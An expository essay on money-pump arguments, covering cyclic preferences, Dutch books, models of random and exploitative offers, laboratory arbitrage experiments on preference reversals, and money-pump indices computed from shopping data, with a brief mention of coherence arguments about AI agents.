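# How often real environments turn cyclic preferences into losses

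## What a money pump is and what it needs

A money pump is a sequence of trades, each acceptable to an agent when it is offered, that leaves the agent with what it started with and less money. The agent may be a person, an animal, a firm, a committee or a computer program. Cyclic preferences expose an agent to such trades. For example, suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If it holds A, it would pay a little to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A. After three small payments, it has A again.

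Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, traces the first example of a money pump to a 1955 paper by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, who credited it to Norman Dalkey, and traces the name to a 1965 paper. Philosophers have mostly used money pumps to argue about whether cyclic preferences are irrational. How often such preferences cost people money is a separate, empirical question.

That empirical question has some bearing on predictions about artificial intelligence. Stuart Armstrong's *Money pumping* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong, assumes that agents can be money-pumped only to the extent that they violate the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard theory of consistent choice. Some writers go on to infer that capable AI systems will stop violating the axioms, and so will have coherent preferences, because violations lead to losses.

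### Preferences, cycles and utility

A preference is an agent's comparison of options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes "X is better than Y", which may be a claim about the world, from "this agent prefers X to Y", which is a claim about the agent. Preferences are transitive if an agent that prefers A to B and B to C always prefers A to C. An agent that has the first two preferences but no view on A against C violates transitivity, but its preferences are cyclic only if it prefers C to A.

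Cyclic preferences are easy to construct. Gustafsson's simplest case is coffee with one, two or three lumps of sugar. The drinker cannot taste a difference of one lump, and when he tastes no difference he prefers less sugar, so he prefers one lump to two and two to three. But he can taste the difference between one lump and three, and he likes sweeter coffee, so he prefers three to one. Each comparison is sensible on its own. The 1955 example is similar. A candidate prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, and that to an assistant professorship at $6,000, because each time the extra prestige outweighs the $500 difference in salary. But the candidate prefers the assistant professorship to the full professorship, because the $1,000 difference outweighs the prestige.

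Expected utility theory rules such circles out. It gives every possible outcome a number, its utility, and ranks risky options by the average of those numbers weighted by probability:

expected utility of X = the sum, over all outcomes o, of u(o) × p(o)

u(o) is the utility of outcome o, and p(o) is its probability under option X. If A has utility 10, B has 4 and getting nothing has 0, a coin toss between A and nothing has an expected utility of 5, so the agent should prefer the toss to getting B for certain. No utilities can represent a cyclic preference, because they would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A).

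Transitivity is one of four axioms that together imply the theory, at least for options with finitely many outcomes. Completeness requires that the agent can compare any two options. Independence requires that the agent's preference between two options stays the same when both are mixed with the same chance of a third. Continuity requires, roughly, that any outcome, however good or bad, can be outweighed if its probability is small enough. Below, coherence means that an agent's preferences and beliefs conform to these axioms and to the laws of probability.

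### The three-good example

An agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by more than a dollar's worth, and it holds A. A dealer offers C in exchange for A and $1, and the agent accepts. The dealer then offers B for C and $1, and finally A for B and $1. The agent accepts both offers. It now holds A, as it did at the start, and is $3 poorer. Nothing in its preferences prevents it from making the same three trades again, which would bring its total loss to $6.

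The agent could have refused every swap and kept A. It would then have had the same good and more money, so the three swaps together are a dominated choice, meaning that an available alternative was better in one respect and worse in none. After the first swap, the agent holds C and has lost $1, which it prefers to where it started. After the second, it holds B and has lost $2, which is already worse than where it started by its own ranking, because it would prefer A to B even if the swaps were free.

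The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on preferences sets out two assumptions that the arithmetic leaves unstated. First, the agent must be able to rank combinations of goods and money, such as "C and a dollar less". Second, however much it has already paid, there must always be some further sum it would give up for the next swap it prefers. Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, writes this requirement as a chain of preferences. At $1 a swap, the agent must prefer C less $1 to A, B less $2 to C less $1, and A less $3 to B less $2. If being $2 down makes the agent too careful with its money to buy back A, the last preference in the chain fails.

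The counterpart to a money pump for beliefs is a Dutch book, a set of bets that the agent finds acceptable one by one but that together guarantee it a loss. In *Dutch Book Arguments*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Bayesian epistemology, the simplest case is an agent that assigns a probability of 0.51 both to a statement and to its denial. The agent will pay 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the statement is true, and the same for a bet that returns $1 if it is false. A bookmaker who sells the agent both bets collects $1.02 and pays out $1 either way.

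### Exploitable and exploited

An agent is exploitable if some sequence of offers would take its money in this way, which we can work out from its preferences alone. It is exploited if somebody actually makes those offers and it accepts them. The encyclopedia's longer entry on the betting case, also titled *Dutch Book Arguments*, notes that an incoherent bettor may never meet a clever bookmaker, and can simply decline to bet with one. Incoherence leads to loss more reliably only in special settings, such as one where the agent must post odds and an opponent out for profit chooses which side of each bet to take.

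The same preferences could also make the agent money. If a dealer mistakenly took the three-good agent around the cycle in the opposite direction, paying it $2 each time to accept the good it likes less, the agent would end up holding A and $6 richer. In the literature on betting, this mirror image is called a "Czech book", a term from the philosopher Alan Hájek. The same inconsistency can therefore expose an agent to a sure loss or a sure gain, depending on who offers to trade with it.

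Gustafsson uses money-pump arguments to defend requirements of rationality. Such an argument has to show that an otherwise rational agent who breaks the requirement would, in some possible situation, pay for something it could have kept for free, despite knowing in advance what offers were coming. Nobody has to make those offers in practice. The agent has to know about them because losing to someone better informed is no sign of irrationality. The standard example doesn't work against an agent with this knowledge, because an agent that foresees all three of the dealer's offers can reason backwards. It would pay to swap B for A at the last offer, so accepting the second offer would leave it with A and $3 less. It would rather stop at C, so it makes only the first swap and pays $1 for something it prefers to A.

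Gustafsson answers with a different schedule of offers, the Upfront Money Pump. The agent holds A, and the dealer first asks for $1 to leave it with A and end the session. If the agent refuses, he will offer B for A, and if it refuses that, he will offer C for A. The agent again works backwards. It would accept C at the last offer, so the middle offer is a choice between B and C, and it would take B. The opening offer is therefore a choice between keeping A for $1 and ending up with B. Since the agent prefers A to B by more than a dollar's worth, it knowingly pays $1 to keep something it already owned. The reasoning seems to me hard to fault on its premises, but it describes a peculiar shop, because the dealer has to announce his later offers in advance and the customer has to believe that he will keep to them.

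The peculiarity doesn't matter for Gustafsson's purpose. He holds that whether an agent is rational should not depend on the situation it is in, so one possible situation that forces an irrational choice is enough to show that the preferences are irrational in every situation. He says that the likelihood of meeting a pump is irrelevant, and that he is not trying to show that cyclic preferences tend to have bad effects. His conclusion therefore can't be used to predict what will happen to an agent with cyclic preferences, which requires knowing what the agent's surroundings contain.

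### Five conditions for an actual loss

The agent in the example loses its $3 only if five conditions hold at once: the goods can be exchanged, the offers repeat, the offers are selected to fit the agent's preferences, trading costs less than the agent will pay, and the agent keeps accepting. Removing these conditions one at a time shows how much the loss depends on each.

Exchangeable goods are goods the agent can hand back. Let A, B and C be three lunches. If the agent pays $1 to swap A for C and then eats C, it has bought a lunch it preferred and has nothing left to trade for B. Contracts, stamps and currencies are easy to trade repeatedly, unlike meals, holidays and surgery. The agent must also regard the good it gets back as the same good it gave up. Gustafsson discusses the philosopher John Broome's example of a traveller who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome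 to climbing mountains, but prefers climbing to staying at home because he thinks it cowardly to stay at home when the alternative is a mountain. If he regards staying at home as a coward and staying at home because he dislikes Rome as different options, his preferences don't form a cycle that anyone could exploit. Gustafsson replies that the traveller may rationally care about the cowardice but not about the list of alternatives as such, which brings some of these cycles back.

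Without repeated offers, the agent pays at most one fee. A traveller who passes through a market once and pays $1 to swap A for C has made a good bargain by his own preferences. Two offers are enough to leave him worse off than when he started, and it takes three to bring him back to A.

The offers must also arrive in the right order. Whichever of the three goods the agent holds, it would pay to swap for one of the other two and refuse the other. An agent that holds A and is offered only B, which it likes less, keeps A. In Gustafsson's telling of the 1955 story, the candidate loses $60 to a dean, at $20 a swap, and the dean can arrange this because, he says, "a little birdie" has told him what the candidate likes. Somebody has to supply that information, a requirement that the philosopher Adam Bales emphasizes in the case of AI. Rabinowicz points out that the exploiter in a philosophical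 argument must know the agent's attitudes but must not know more than the agent does, or the loss would prove nothing about rationality. Real dealers can know more than the agent, so in this one respect the agent is easier to exploit in practice than in the thought experiment.

The person who chooses the offers need not mean any harm. *A Deluxe Money Pump* (Dougherty 2014) replaces the exploiter with an ice-cream seller who wants his customers to have the flavour they like and asks for a token fee, as small as they please. His customer still ends up with less money and gets nothing in return. An agent can even trade its way around the cycle without anyone choosing the offers.

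Trading costs can make a money pump unprofitable even when the proof behind it holds. For the proof, Gustafsson needs only that an agent which prefers one thing to another would pay something for it, perhaps a minimal amount. A dealer needs that amount to cover transport, paperwork and his time. Suppose the agent's preferences form a cycle of three swaps, and it will pay at most $1 for each. If each swap costs the dealer $1.20, he won't trade, and the agent loses nothing. If each costs him 40 cents, he makes $1.80 per cycle. The agent still loses $3, of which $1.20 goes on trading costs.

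The last condition is that the agent keeps accepting. A person who notices on the second cycle that he has held A before can refuse, change his mind about C, or stop dealing with this dealer. Foresight stops the standard pump, but it can fail against the persistent exploiter Rabinowicz imagines, who makes offers at three fixed times and repeats any offer the agent has refused. The agent can foresee that if it refused the first time, it would accept the next two offers and finish with B and $2 less, which it ranks below A and $3 less. So it trades all three times. Rabinowicz argues that the agent would avoid this loss by deciding on the whole series at once, since nobody who prefers more money to less would choose all three trades over refusing everything. He adds that people find this difficult when the decisions are spread over time.

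An agent that finds a way to stop trading around the cycle may still have cyclic preferences. Levy's *Money Pumps, Synchronic and Diachronic* (2014) reviews objections in which the agent escapes exploitation but remains irrational. Cubitt and Sugden's *On money pumps* (2001) shows more generally that behaviour can be invulnerable to money pumps even if it meets none of the standard consistency assumptions. Where losses do put pressure on agents, the agents may therefore learn when to refuse a trade but keep their cyclic preferences.

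### Inconsistent offers that belong to nobody

A set of offers can form a cycle even when every agent behind them is consistent. Suppose that Ann will give B and $1 for A, Ben will give C and $1 for B, and Cleo will give A and $1 for C. A visitor who arrives with A can trade with Ann, then Ben, then Cleo, and leave with A and $3. If one person had made all three offers, they would show exactly the cyclic preference of the example. But Ann, Ben and Cleo each got something they wanted at a price they were happy to pay. They could have saved the $3 by trading among themselves, so it was in effect a fee for connecting them.

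A market can have inconsistent prices without any one participant facing a sure loss. Suppose one bookmaker sells, for 48 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow, and another sells, for 49 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if it stays dry. A customer who buys both spends 97 cents and collects $1. This is arbitrage, a profit without market risk from prices that are inconsistent with one another. Yet each bookmaker may have coherent beliefs about the weather, and neither has accepted a sure loss. If it rains, the first loses 52 cents and the second gains 49; if it stays dry, the first gains 48 cents and the second loses 51. Together they lose three cents either way, but they are not a single agent with preferences.

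## How fast a cyclic preference loses money under random and chosen offers

In the standard money pump, a dealer makes exactly the offers needed to take money from an agent with cyclic preferences. We can see how much of the loss is due to the dealer by replacing him with one who picks offers at random. The model below uses invented numbers, so it can't be used to estimate what any real agent loses, but it shows which features of an environment the loss depends on.

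As before, the agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and it holds one of the three. A dealer stocks n kinds of good, including A, B and C. In each round he draws one kind uniformly at random and offers it in exchange for the agent's current good plus a fee e. The agent accepts if it prefers the new good to the one it holds. It does not look ahead, and it never becomes less willing to pay the fee.

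### A cycle with nothing above it

Suppose first that the agent prefers nothing outside the cycle to the goods in it. Then at any time it will accept only the next good in the cycle, which is one of the n kinds. It accepts each offer with probability 1/n, so a swap takes n offers on average and a full circuit of three swaps takes 3n.

With n = 100, a random dealer needs an average of 300 offers to take the agent once around the cycle, while an exploiter who knows the agent's preferences needs 3. If the fee is $1 per trade, the agent loses an average of one cent per offer to the random dealer and a dollar per offer to the exploiter.

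The random dealer is slow, but nothing in the model stops him. The protection his slowness gives depends on how often offers arrive. A circuit takes most of a year at one offer a day, but only 18 minutes at a thousand offers an hour.

### Exit options

A person who holds one of three mediocre goods would usually be glad to swap it for something else. An exit option is a good outside the cycle that the agent prefers to everything in it, so getting one ends the losses. If m of the dealer's n kinds of goods are exit options, the agent will accept m + 1 kinds: the next good in the cycle and the m exit options. Each of these is equally likely to turn up first, so the agent's next swap is a step round the cycle with probability 1/(m + 1), and otherwise the agent leaves the cycle.

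To take at least k steps round the cycle, the agent must k times in a row be offered the next good in the cycle before any of the m exit options. This has probability (1/(m + 1))^k. A full circuit takes three steps, so its probability is (1/(m + 1))^3, which is 1 in 1,331 with ten exit options.

The expected number of steps before leaving is the sum of these probabilities over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on:

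1/(m + 1) + 1/(m + 1)^2 + 1/(m + 1)^3 + … = 1/m

If each step costs a fee e and there are m exits, the expected loss from cycling is e/m. With ten exits and a $1 fee, the agent loses ten cents on average. Even with a single exit, the expected loss is only one fee, and the chance of a full circuit is 1 in 8. The agent also pays a fee to take the exit, but the model doesn't include this in the loss because the agent gets something it wanted more than any good in the cycle.

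These results don't depend on n, the size of the dealer's stock, because goods the agent doesn't want delay its next step round the cycle and its exit equally. With n = 100 and m = 10, the agent leaves after ten offers on average, which at a cent per offer again comes to ten cents.

### What the exploiter adds

An exploiter earns more than the random dealer because he makes the offers in the right order, which makes the loss 100 times as fast when n = 100, and because he withholds the exit options, which removes the limit on the total loss. Withholding them is profitable even if the dealer doesn't know how the agent ranks A, B and C. If he offers only those three, at random, he completes a circuit every nine offers on average, for as long as the agent keeps trading.

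An exploiter earns much less if he can't keep other offers away from the agent. If the agent also receives one random offer after each of his, drawn from 100 kinds of which ten are exits, it pays him ten fees on average before leaving. That is still far more than the ten cents it loses when all offers are random, but he can no longer collect fees indefinitely.

Trading costs reduce the dealer's income further. If each swap costs him c, he earns 3(e − c) per circuit, and nothing if c is at least e. Refused offers can also cost him money. If each offer costs one cent to make, the random dealer with 100 kinds of good spends a dollar on offers for every $1 fee he collects, so he makes no profit even if the swaps are free. The exploiter, whose offers are always accepted, spends one cent per fee. But high costs protect the agent only from people who trade for profit. In a swap club where the fee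 just covers the postage, an agent with cyclic preferences still pays e for every step, although nobody gains from it.

Even the minimal fee that the philosophical proof relies on may not exist. *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump* points out that if a dollar is too much for the agent, the dealer can ask for something less valuable, or for a small chance of paying the dollar. But he needs a physical device to produce that chance, and no device can produce arbitrarily small chances.

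Some losses of this kind occur without an exploiter or a dealer who picks offers at random. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) opens with a consumer who buys one bundle of goods in the first period, when it costs $1 more than a second bundle, and buys the second bundle in the next period, when it costs $1 more than the first. An arbitrageur could make $1 in each period by selling the consumer the bundle they want and buying the other. Even without an arbitrageur, the consumer spends $2 more than if they had bought the same bundles in the opposite order.

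### How orderly the other preferences must be

The exit results assume that the agent's preferences are consistent everywhere outside the cycle. At the opposite extreme, a separate coin toss permanently fixes the agent's preference between each pair of n goods. A given good beats all n − 1 others with probability 1/2^(n−1). At most one good can beat all the others, so we can add these probabilities to get the chance that some good does, which is n/2^(n−1).

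If a coin flip decides which good the agent prefers in each pair, the chance that one good beats all the others is 75% for three goods, because two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. For ten goods, it is about 2%. When no good beats all the others, there is always another good that the agent would swap for the one it holds. Rubinstein and Segal (2011), in *On the Likelihood of Cyclic Comparisons*, use older theorems to show that the chance of a single cycle running through all the goods approaches certainty as their number grows. The agent also loses money much faster than it would if it preferred only one other good to whatever it held. With 100 goods, it would prefer roughly half of them to the one it held, so it would pay a fee at about every second random offer instead of every hundredth.

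The low losses therefore depend on preferences that follow a ranking with very few exceptions. *Robust Bounds on Choosing from Large Tournaments* (2018) analyses rankings with occasional upsets, in which a lower-ranked option beats a higher-ranked one with some small probability. If there are many options and that probability is well above 1/n, where n is the number of options, then almost certainly no option beats all the rest and all of them lie in one cycle. For example, with 100 goods and a 1% chance of an upset in each pair, the top-ranked good beats the other 99 with probability 0.99^99, or about 37%. With a 5% chance of an upset, the figure is below 1%. An agent could therefore agree with a sensible ranking on 95% of pairs and still have no good at which it would stop trading.

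The position of an upset matters as much as the number of upsets. Suppose an agent ranks 100 goods in perfect order, except that it prefers the thirteenth to the eleventh. The eleventh, twelfth and thirteenth goods form a cycle with ten exit options above it, so the expected loss is ten cents. If the agent instead prefers the third good to the first, the cycle is at the top of the ranking with no exit options above it (m = 0), and the agent loses a cent per offer forever.

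*Testing Transitivity* gave 22 participants each choice between gambles 60 times over 30 sessions. Their choices were far from random, and most participants chose consistently with transitivity. Seven showed significant evidence of intransitive patterns at least part of the time. Applying the model to them would require knowing whether they have exit options above the cycle, which a cycle among a few gambles doesn't reveal. The model also keeps preferences fixed, whereas the experiment found evidence that 14 participants' preferences changed over time.

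Rubinstein and Segal mainly study an agent whose preferences are not fixed. To compare two lotteries, it draws one sample outcome from each and prefers the lottery with the higher outcome. It draws fresh samples for every comparison. For any three lotteries, the chance that its three comparisons form a cycle is at most 8/27, or about 30%. An exploiter would find it hard to plan for such an agent, because a cycle he has found may be gone when he next makes offers. Random offers could cost the agent more than they cost one with a stable cycle. If three lotteries are evenly matched, it accepts about half the offers to swap one for another and never settles on one.

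Rubinstein and Segal also show that a helper who controls the order of comparisons can help the agent avoid cycles. In a variant where the agent remembers its latest sample but not earlier ones, the chance of a cycle can reach 1/4. For lotteries with two possible outcomes each, a helper who picks the best order lowers the maximum to 1/16. A helper who also sees the results of the first comparison before choosing the next can prevent cycles altogether.

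### Published models of random offers

The random dealer, without the fee, is familiar from the mathematics of tournaments. Laslier and Laslier (2013), in *Reinforcement learning from comparisons*, describe a process that compares the current option with a randomly drawn challenger and keeps the winner. If one option beats all the others, the process ends there. Otherwise, it eventually enters the "top cycle", the smallest group of options that no outside option beats, and keeps moving among those options forever. This generalizes the exit result, since the agent eventually leaves a cycle lower in the ranking and stays permanently only in one at the top.

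*The Evolution of Collective Choice under Majority Rule* (Okada and Sawa, 2020) studies a committee that votes each period between its current policy and a randomly drawn rival. Members sometimes vote against their own preferences by accident. When such accidents are rare, the committee spends nearly all its time at the policy that beats every other by simple majority, if there is one, and otherwise within the top cycle.

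Real offers are often neither random nor chosen by an exploiter, because sellers restock what sold well. Laslier and Laslier model something close to this with an urn of coloured balls, one colour for each option. They draw three balls, compare the options, and add a ball of the winner's colour, so that winners come up more often later. If one option beats all the others, it takes over the urn. If the top of the ranking is a three-good cycle, those three goods take over, and each tends towards a third of the balls. (With two balls per draw the inferior options still fade away, but the shares of the remaining three may never settle.)

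If the dealer's stock of 100 kinds evolved in this way, a circuit would eventually take 9 offers on average instead of 300, even though nobody had tried to learn the agent's preferences. The same process would protect an agent that preferred some good to everything in its cycle and preferred nothing to that good, since the dealer would come to offer little else. This extension to swaps is only suggestive, because customers in the urn model choose from small samples and don't give up a good they already hold in exchange.

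In *Limiting Distributions for Continuous State Markov Voting Models*, Ferejohn, McKelvey and Packel (1981) model voting as a series of random proposals, each of which defeats the current policy and replaces it. When the conditions for a stable outcome narrowly fail, the majority's preferences are totally cyclic, yet policy stays concentrated around a central region. They conclude that the chaos "is not probabilistically significant". An agent in the same position would hold something reasonably good most of the time, but it would keep losing money if it paid a fee for every swap.

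In some published models the swaps are free. In Piotrowski and Makowski's *Cat's Dilemma*, a cat is offered three foods two at a time and must eat one of each pair. Every food contains something the others lack, so the cat does best if each makes up a third of its diet. Nobody picks the pairs to help or harm the cat. If all three pairs are equally common, a cat that always takes fish over meat, meat over milk and milk over fish gets this balanced diet. It pays no fee, and it eats what it chooses, so it has nothing to trade back.

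The cat's cycle has no advantage, however, since tossing a coin over every pair would balance its diet equally well. Piotrowski and Makowski calculate that the cat can balance its diet under two thirds of the possible mixes of pairs, and can do so by choosing cyclically under four ninths. Wherever balance is possible, they find that the cat can reach it without cyclic preferences. Turocy (2007), in *On the sufficiency of transitive preferences*, argues more generally that when chance decides which options are available, transitive methods of choice can reach any outcome that intransitive ones can. In these models, cyclic choosing under random offers brings neither loss nor gain. The loss in the random-dealer model comes from the fee and from goods that the agent can hand back.

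A party with its own aims doesn't necessarily exploit a cyclic chooser. In *Do transitive preferences always result in indifferent divisions?*, Makowski, Piotrowski and Sładkowski (2015) replace Nature with a second cat that also wants a balanced diet. The first cat sets aside one of three foods, the second eats one of the other two, and the first then chooses between the food it set aside and the one left over. If the second cat achieves a balanced diet, the first can achieve one only by choosing cyclically or, in the limiting case, by tossing a coin over every pair.

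## Attempts to money-pump people in the laboratory and in shopping records

The agent in the random-dealer model never tires of trading. To find out whether people behave like that, Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, searched for studies that had run a money pump on a person. They combined "money pump" and "Dutch book" with words for transitivity and intransitivity, and found 107 articles. None of the articles reported anyone continually exploiting a person through intransitive choices among three or more options.

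This doesn't mean that 107 attempts failed, because the search terms pick up philosophical arguments about transitivity as readily as experiments. Arkes and his co-authors read an article in full only if its title or abstract suggested an empirical test. They also set a demanding standard. Someone who lost money by going round a cycle once and then refused to continue would not have counted.

Their second search was for preference reversal, an inconsistency in which a person chooses one gamble over another but puts a higher price on the one they rejected. The search found 1,036 articles, but only four tested whether people lost anything through reversals. In all four, experimenters took money from subjects who showed reversals, and the subjects soon became less profitable to exploit.

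### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, were the first to report preference reversals. In one of their pairs of bets, the safer bet gives 35 chances in 36 of winning $4, and otherwise loses $1. The riskier bet gives 11 chances in 36 of winning $16, and otherwise loses $1.50. On average the two bets are worth almost the same, $3.86 and $3.85.

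Many people choose the safer of two bets but ask a higher price for the riskier one. Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, a review of this literature, reports that when Lichtenstein and Slovic's subjects played for real payoffs, 32% of their responses followed this pattern and only 5% followed the opposite one. Lichtenstein and Slovic explain that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win, such as $16, and adjusting it downwards too little, so the price ends up too high. The economists Grether and Plott set out to discredit the finding in 1979 but confirmed it. In their experiment, people who played for real money asked more for the riskier bet in 70% of the cases where they had chosen the safer one, compared with 56% for people on a fixed payment.

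Arkes and colleagues give an example of how somebody could exploit this. A woman with $2 chooses lottery ticket A over ticket B, but says she would sell A for $3 and B for $5. A dealer sells her B for $5, which leaves her $3 in debt. He then offers her A in exchange for B, and she accepts because she prefers A. Finally, he buys A from her for $3. She now has no ticket and no money, and the dealer has her $2, the difference between her two prices.

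Her choices alone may not be cyclic, even though her answers seem to form a cycle: she prefers A to B, values B at $5, prefers $5 to $3, and values A at $3. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman tested this in 1990 by asking subjects to choose between each bet and a fixed sum between the two prices, such as $4 here. Of the 620 reversals for which Braga gives results, only 10% involved cyclic choices. In 84%, subjects preferred the fixed sum to the riskier bet, even though they had priced the bet higher.

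Most reversals therefore come from a mismatch between two ways of asking about preferences, which limits how they can be exploited. If the woman would rather have $4 than B, she will not willingly pay $5 for B, and the dealer can make his first trade only by holding her to the price she named.

### The four arbitrage experiments

The experimenters held their subjects to their prices. In *Preference reversal and arbitrage*, the earliest of the four studies, Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985) had each subject choose between the bets in six pairs and then price all twelve bets. They told one group that the experimenters might make any transaction consistent with a subject's decisions, but did not mention a money pump. When the subjects had finished, the experimenters carried out the three trades once, with real money, for each pair in which a subject had chosen one bet but priced the other higher.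 Everyone then repeated all the tasks.

In the first run, according to Braga, subjects in this group reversed on 2.42 pairs on average, and the two prices differed by an average of $3.27. Since a subject lost that difference on each reversal, the average loss was about $7.90, more than the $7 the experimenters gave each subject at the start. In the second run, the group averaged 1.60 reversals and the average difference was $1.77, for a loss of about $2.80. Subjects in a second group, whom nobody exploited, went from an average of 1.89 reversals to 1.68.

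Reviewers disagree about what this experiment found. Arkes and colleagues say that arbitrage made reversals 39% less costly but no less frequent, while Braga concludes that people became less inconsistent after losing money. They appear to be relying on different comparisons. Across both runs, the exploited group's price differences were 39% smaller than the other group's, but it made slightly more reversals. Between the first run and the second, however, the exploited group's reversals fell by a third and the other group's by only 11%. The change between runs is the better evidence about learning, because nobody had lost money to the pump until the first run was over.

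Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, reduced the experiment to the money pump alone. Subjects saw one pair of bets at a time, said which they preferred and gave a fair price for each, knowing that they would have to make any trade that agreed with their answers. Anyone who reversed lost money immediately and then answered again about the same pair. Arkes and colleagues report that reversals fell from 55 to one after three transactions in a group with no limit on transactions, and from 39 to five where the experimenters allowed at most two.

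Braga counts people instead of reversals, which shows how many lost money. Of 83 subjects, 29 reversed on the first pair and stopped after an average of 1.7 rounds of arbitrage. Another 17 reversed for the first time on the second or third pair, so more than half the subjects lost money at least once. On the third pair, one of the 40 people who had already lost money reversed, compared with six of the 43 who had not.

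Chu and Chu's subjects never got to play the bets, however, so their tastes in gambles were irrelevant, as Braga points out. They could avoid every loss by giving any consistent set of answers. The experiment shows that people learn to do this quickly, but it can't show whether their preferences became more consistent.

In the next experiment, reported in *Rationality spillovers*, Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003) tested whether the lesson would carry over to other decisions. They exposed people to arbitrage in one set of choices and also asked them about lotteries in a setting without a market. Arkes and colleagues report that the rate of reversals began at 33%, halved after three rounds of arbitrage and fell below 5% after the ninth. The improvement extended to hypothetical lotteries with environmental outcomes, such as seeing a grizzly bear. People became consistent mainly by lowering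 the price they put on the riskier lottery, as we would expect from Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation if that price had been too high.

In *Rationality Crossovers*, Cherry and Shogren (2007) found that after three rounds of arbitrage, all but two of their 54 participants had stopped reversing their preferences. In one version of the experiment, they described money pumps with hypothetical examples instead of taking money. This had similar effects, so an explanation may be enough to protect people who have never met an exploiter.

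### How far the learning extends

Arkes and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence that incoherence is costly, or that people would fail to learn to avoid the costs. The experiments support the claim about learning better than the claim about costs. Only four of 1,036 articles tested for losses, so researchers could not have found many, and all four experiments did take money from people. The losses were small and soon ended, but most subjects in Chu and Chu's experiment lost money at least once.

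The speed of learning may also owe something to how obvious the losses were. In Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept in Repeated Markets*, the main criticism of the arbitrage experiments is that ordinary buyers and sellers rarely face such a transparent pump. A subject who loses $2 within minutes of giving two inconsistent answers can easily see why. Outside the laboratory, they argue, this usually happens only in confidence tricks. People probably protect themselves from those with simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers at the door or by e-mail, and such rules work just as well for someone whose preferences are inconsistent. (Contracts designed to profit from consumers' inconsistent choices are a different matter, and are usually much less transparent.)

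People might still learn consistency in an ordinary market, because mistakes there can lose them money. Loomes and colleagues analyse auctions in which the price depends on other people's bids. This kind of market corrects only the errors that affect a trade. Suppose a bidder values a gamble at $4 but bids $5. If the price is $4.50, they pay 50 cents more than the gamble is worth to them and have a reason to bid less next time. If the price is $3, they pay less than the gamble is worth to them, and if it is $6, they buy nothing. The mistake loses them no money in either case, so they have no reason to correct it.

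In a 1996 experiment by Cox and Grether, repeated auctions removed the bias toward one kind of preference reversal, but many reversals remained. Groups of five people offered to sell the same bet in five successive auctions, and the lowest bidder in each sold it at the second-lowest price. Braga reports that among subjects who chose the safer bet, the share who asked more for the riskier one fell from 75% in the first auction to 28% in the fifth, while among those who chose the riskier bet, the share who asked more for the safer one rose from 8% to 33%.

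Even the improvement may have had little to do with people discovering their preferences. The second-lowest of five prices is below the middle one, so a seller who copies the last market price will tend to ask for less. Loomes and colleagues argue that copying lowers the asking price of the riskier bet more, because people are less sure what it is worth. Copying would therefore make reversals rarer even if nobody learned anything about the bets. When they ran repeated markets that controlled for this effect, the gap between buying and selling prices shrank with experience, but preference reversals did not become rarer.

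Other evidence better supports the idea that markets and money make people consistent. In *The Market*, List and Millimet report a field experiment with more than 800 subjects in which market experience made preferences more consistent. In a smaller study, the economist Peter Bohm asked 26 Swedish students to choose between a used Volvo and a used Opel, with a real chance of getting one free, and held an auction for those who wanted to buy. The bids of 22 students agreed with their choices, and the other four bid the same for both cars. Braga doubts that this tells us much about gambles. Bohm treated the Opel as the riskier bet because it was more fun but more likely to break down. However, fun is not a sum of money that could raise a buyer's bid.

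Some reversals may also be mistakes. In *Preference Reversals*, Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz re-examined earlier experiments and found that when subjects had a financial incentive to answer truthfully, stable preferences with random errors could explain the results. An exploiter could still profit from a random error if he could hold the person to the mistaken choice. But he could not count on the person repeating the error, as with Rubinstein and Segal's agent that draws fresh samples.

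### What an arbitrageur could have taken from shoppers

In experiments, researchers have found few people to exploit and have exploited them only briefly. Supermarket records cover many ordinary purchases, and in 2011 Echenique, Lee and Shum proposed measuring inconsistency in them with a money-pump index, the amount an arbitrageur could have made from a shopper's inconsistent purchases. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when another would have cost less, economists infer, without asking, that the shopper prefers the first basket. Several purchases can then reveal a cycle, which violates a consistency requirement called the generalized axiom of revealed preference.

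The smallest such cycle takes two purchases, like those of the consumer who bought each of two bundles when it was the more expensive one. Suppose the two goods are coffee and honey, with figures taken from *Revealed preference with optimal transport*. In the first week, coffee costs $1 a jar and honey $2, and a shopper buys one jar of coffee and two of honey for $5. In the second week, the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys two jars of coffee and one of honey, again for $5. Each week the other basket would have cost $4. The shopper has therefore chosen the first basket over the second and then the second over the first.

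For a cycle of K purchases, the sum an arbitrageur could extract is:

sum, over k = 1 to K, of p(k) · (x(k) − x(k+1)), where x(K+1) = x(1)

Here x(k) is the basket in the kth purchase of the cycle, p(k) is the list of prices at the time, and the dot means multiplying each quantity by its price and adding the results. We take what each basket cost, subtract what the next basket in the cycle would have cost at the same prices, and add up the differences. For the two weeks of coffee and honey, this gives ($5 − $4) + ($5 − $4) = $2, or 20% of what the shopper spent.

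Most shoppers make far more than two purchases, so giving each shopper a single figure requires a way to combine cycles. Echenique, Lee and Shum took the mean or median over the cycles that violate the axiom. This can require a lot of checking, since just ten purchases can form 1,112,073 trading cycles. In 2013 Smeulders and colleagues used the largest amount that any one cycle would yield. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* calculates the most an arbitrageur could extract from the whole record by supplying the same baskets but buying them in a cheaper order. This total is never smaller than the other two measures. It also equals the least the shopper can have overspent, whatever their tastes, provided that their total satisfaction is the sum of the satisfaction they get from each basket.

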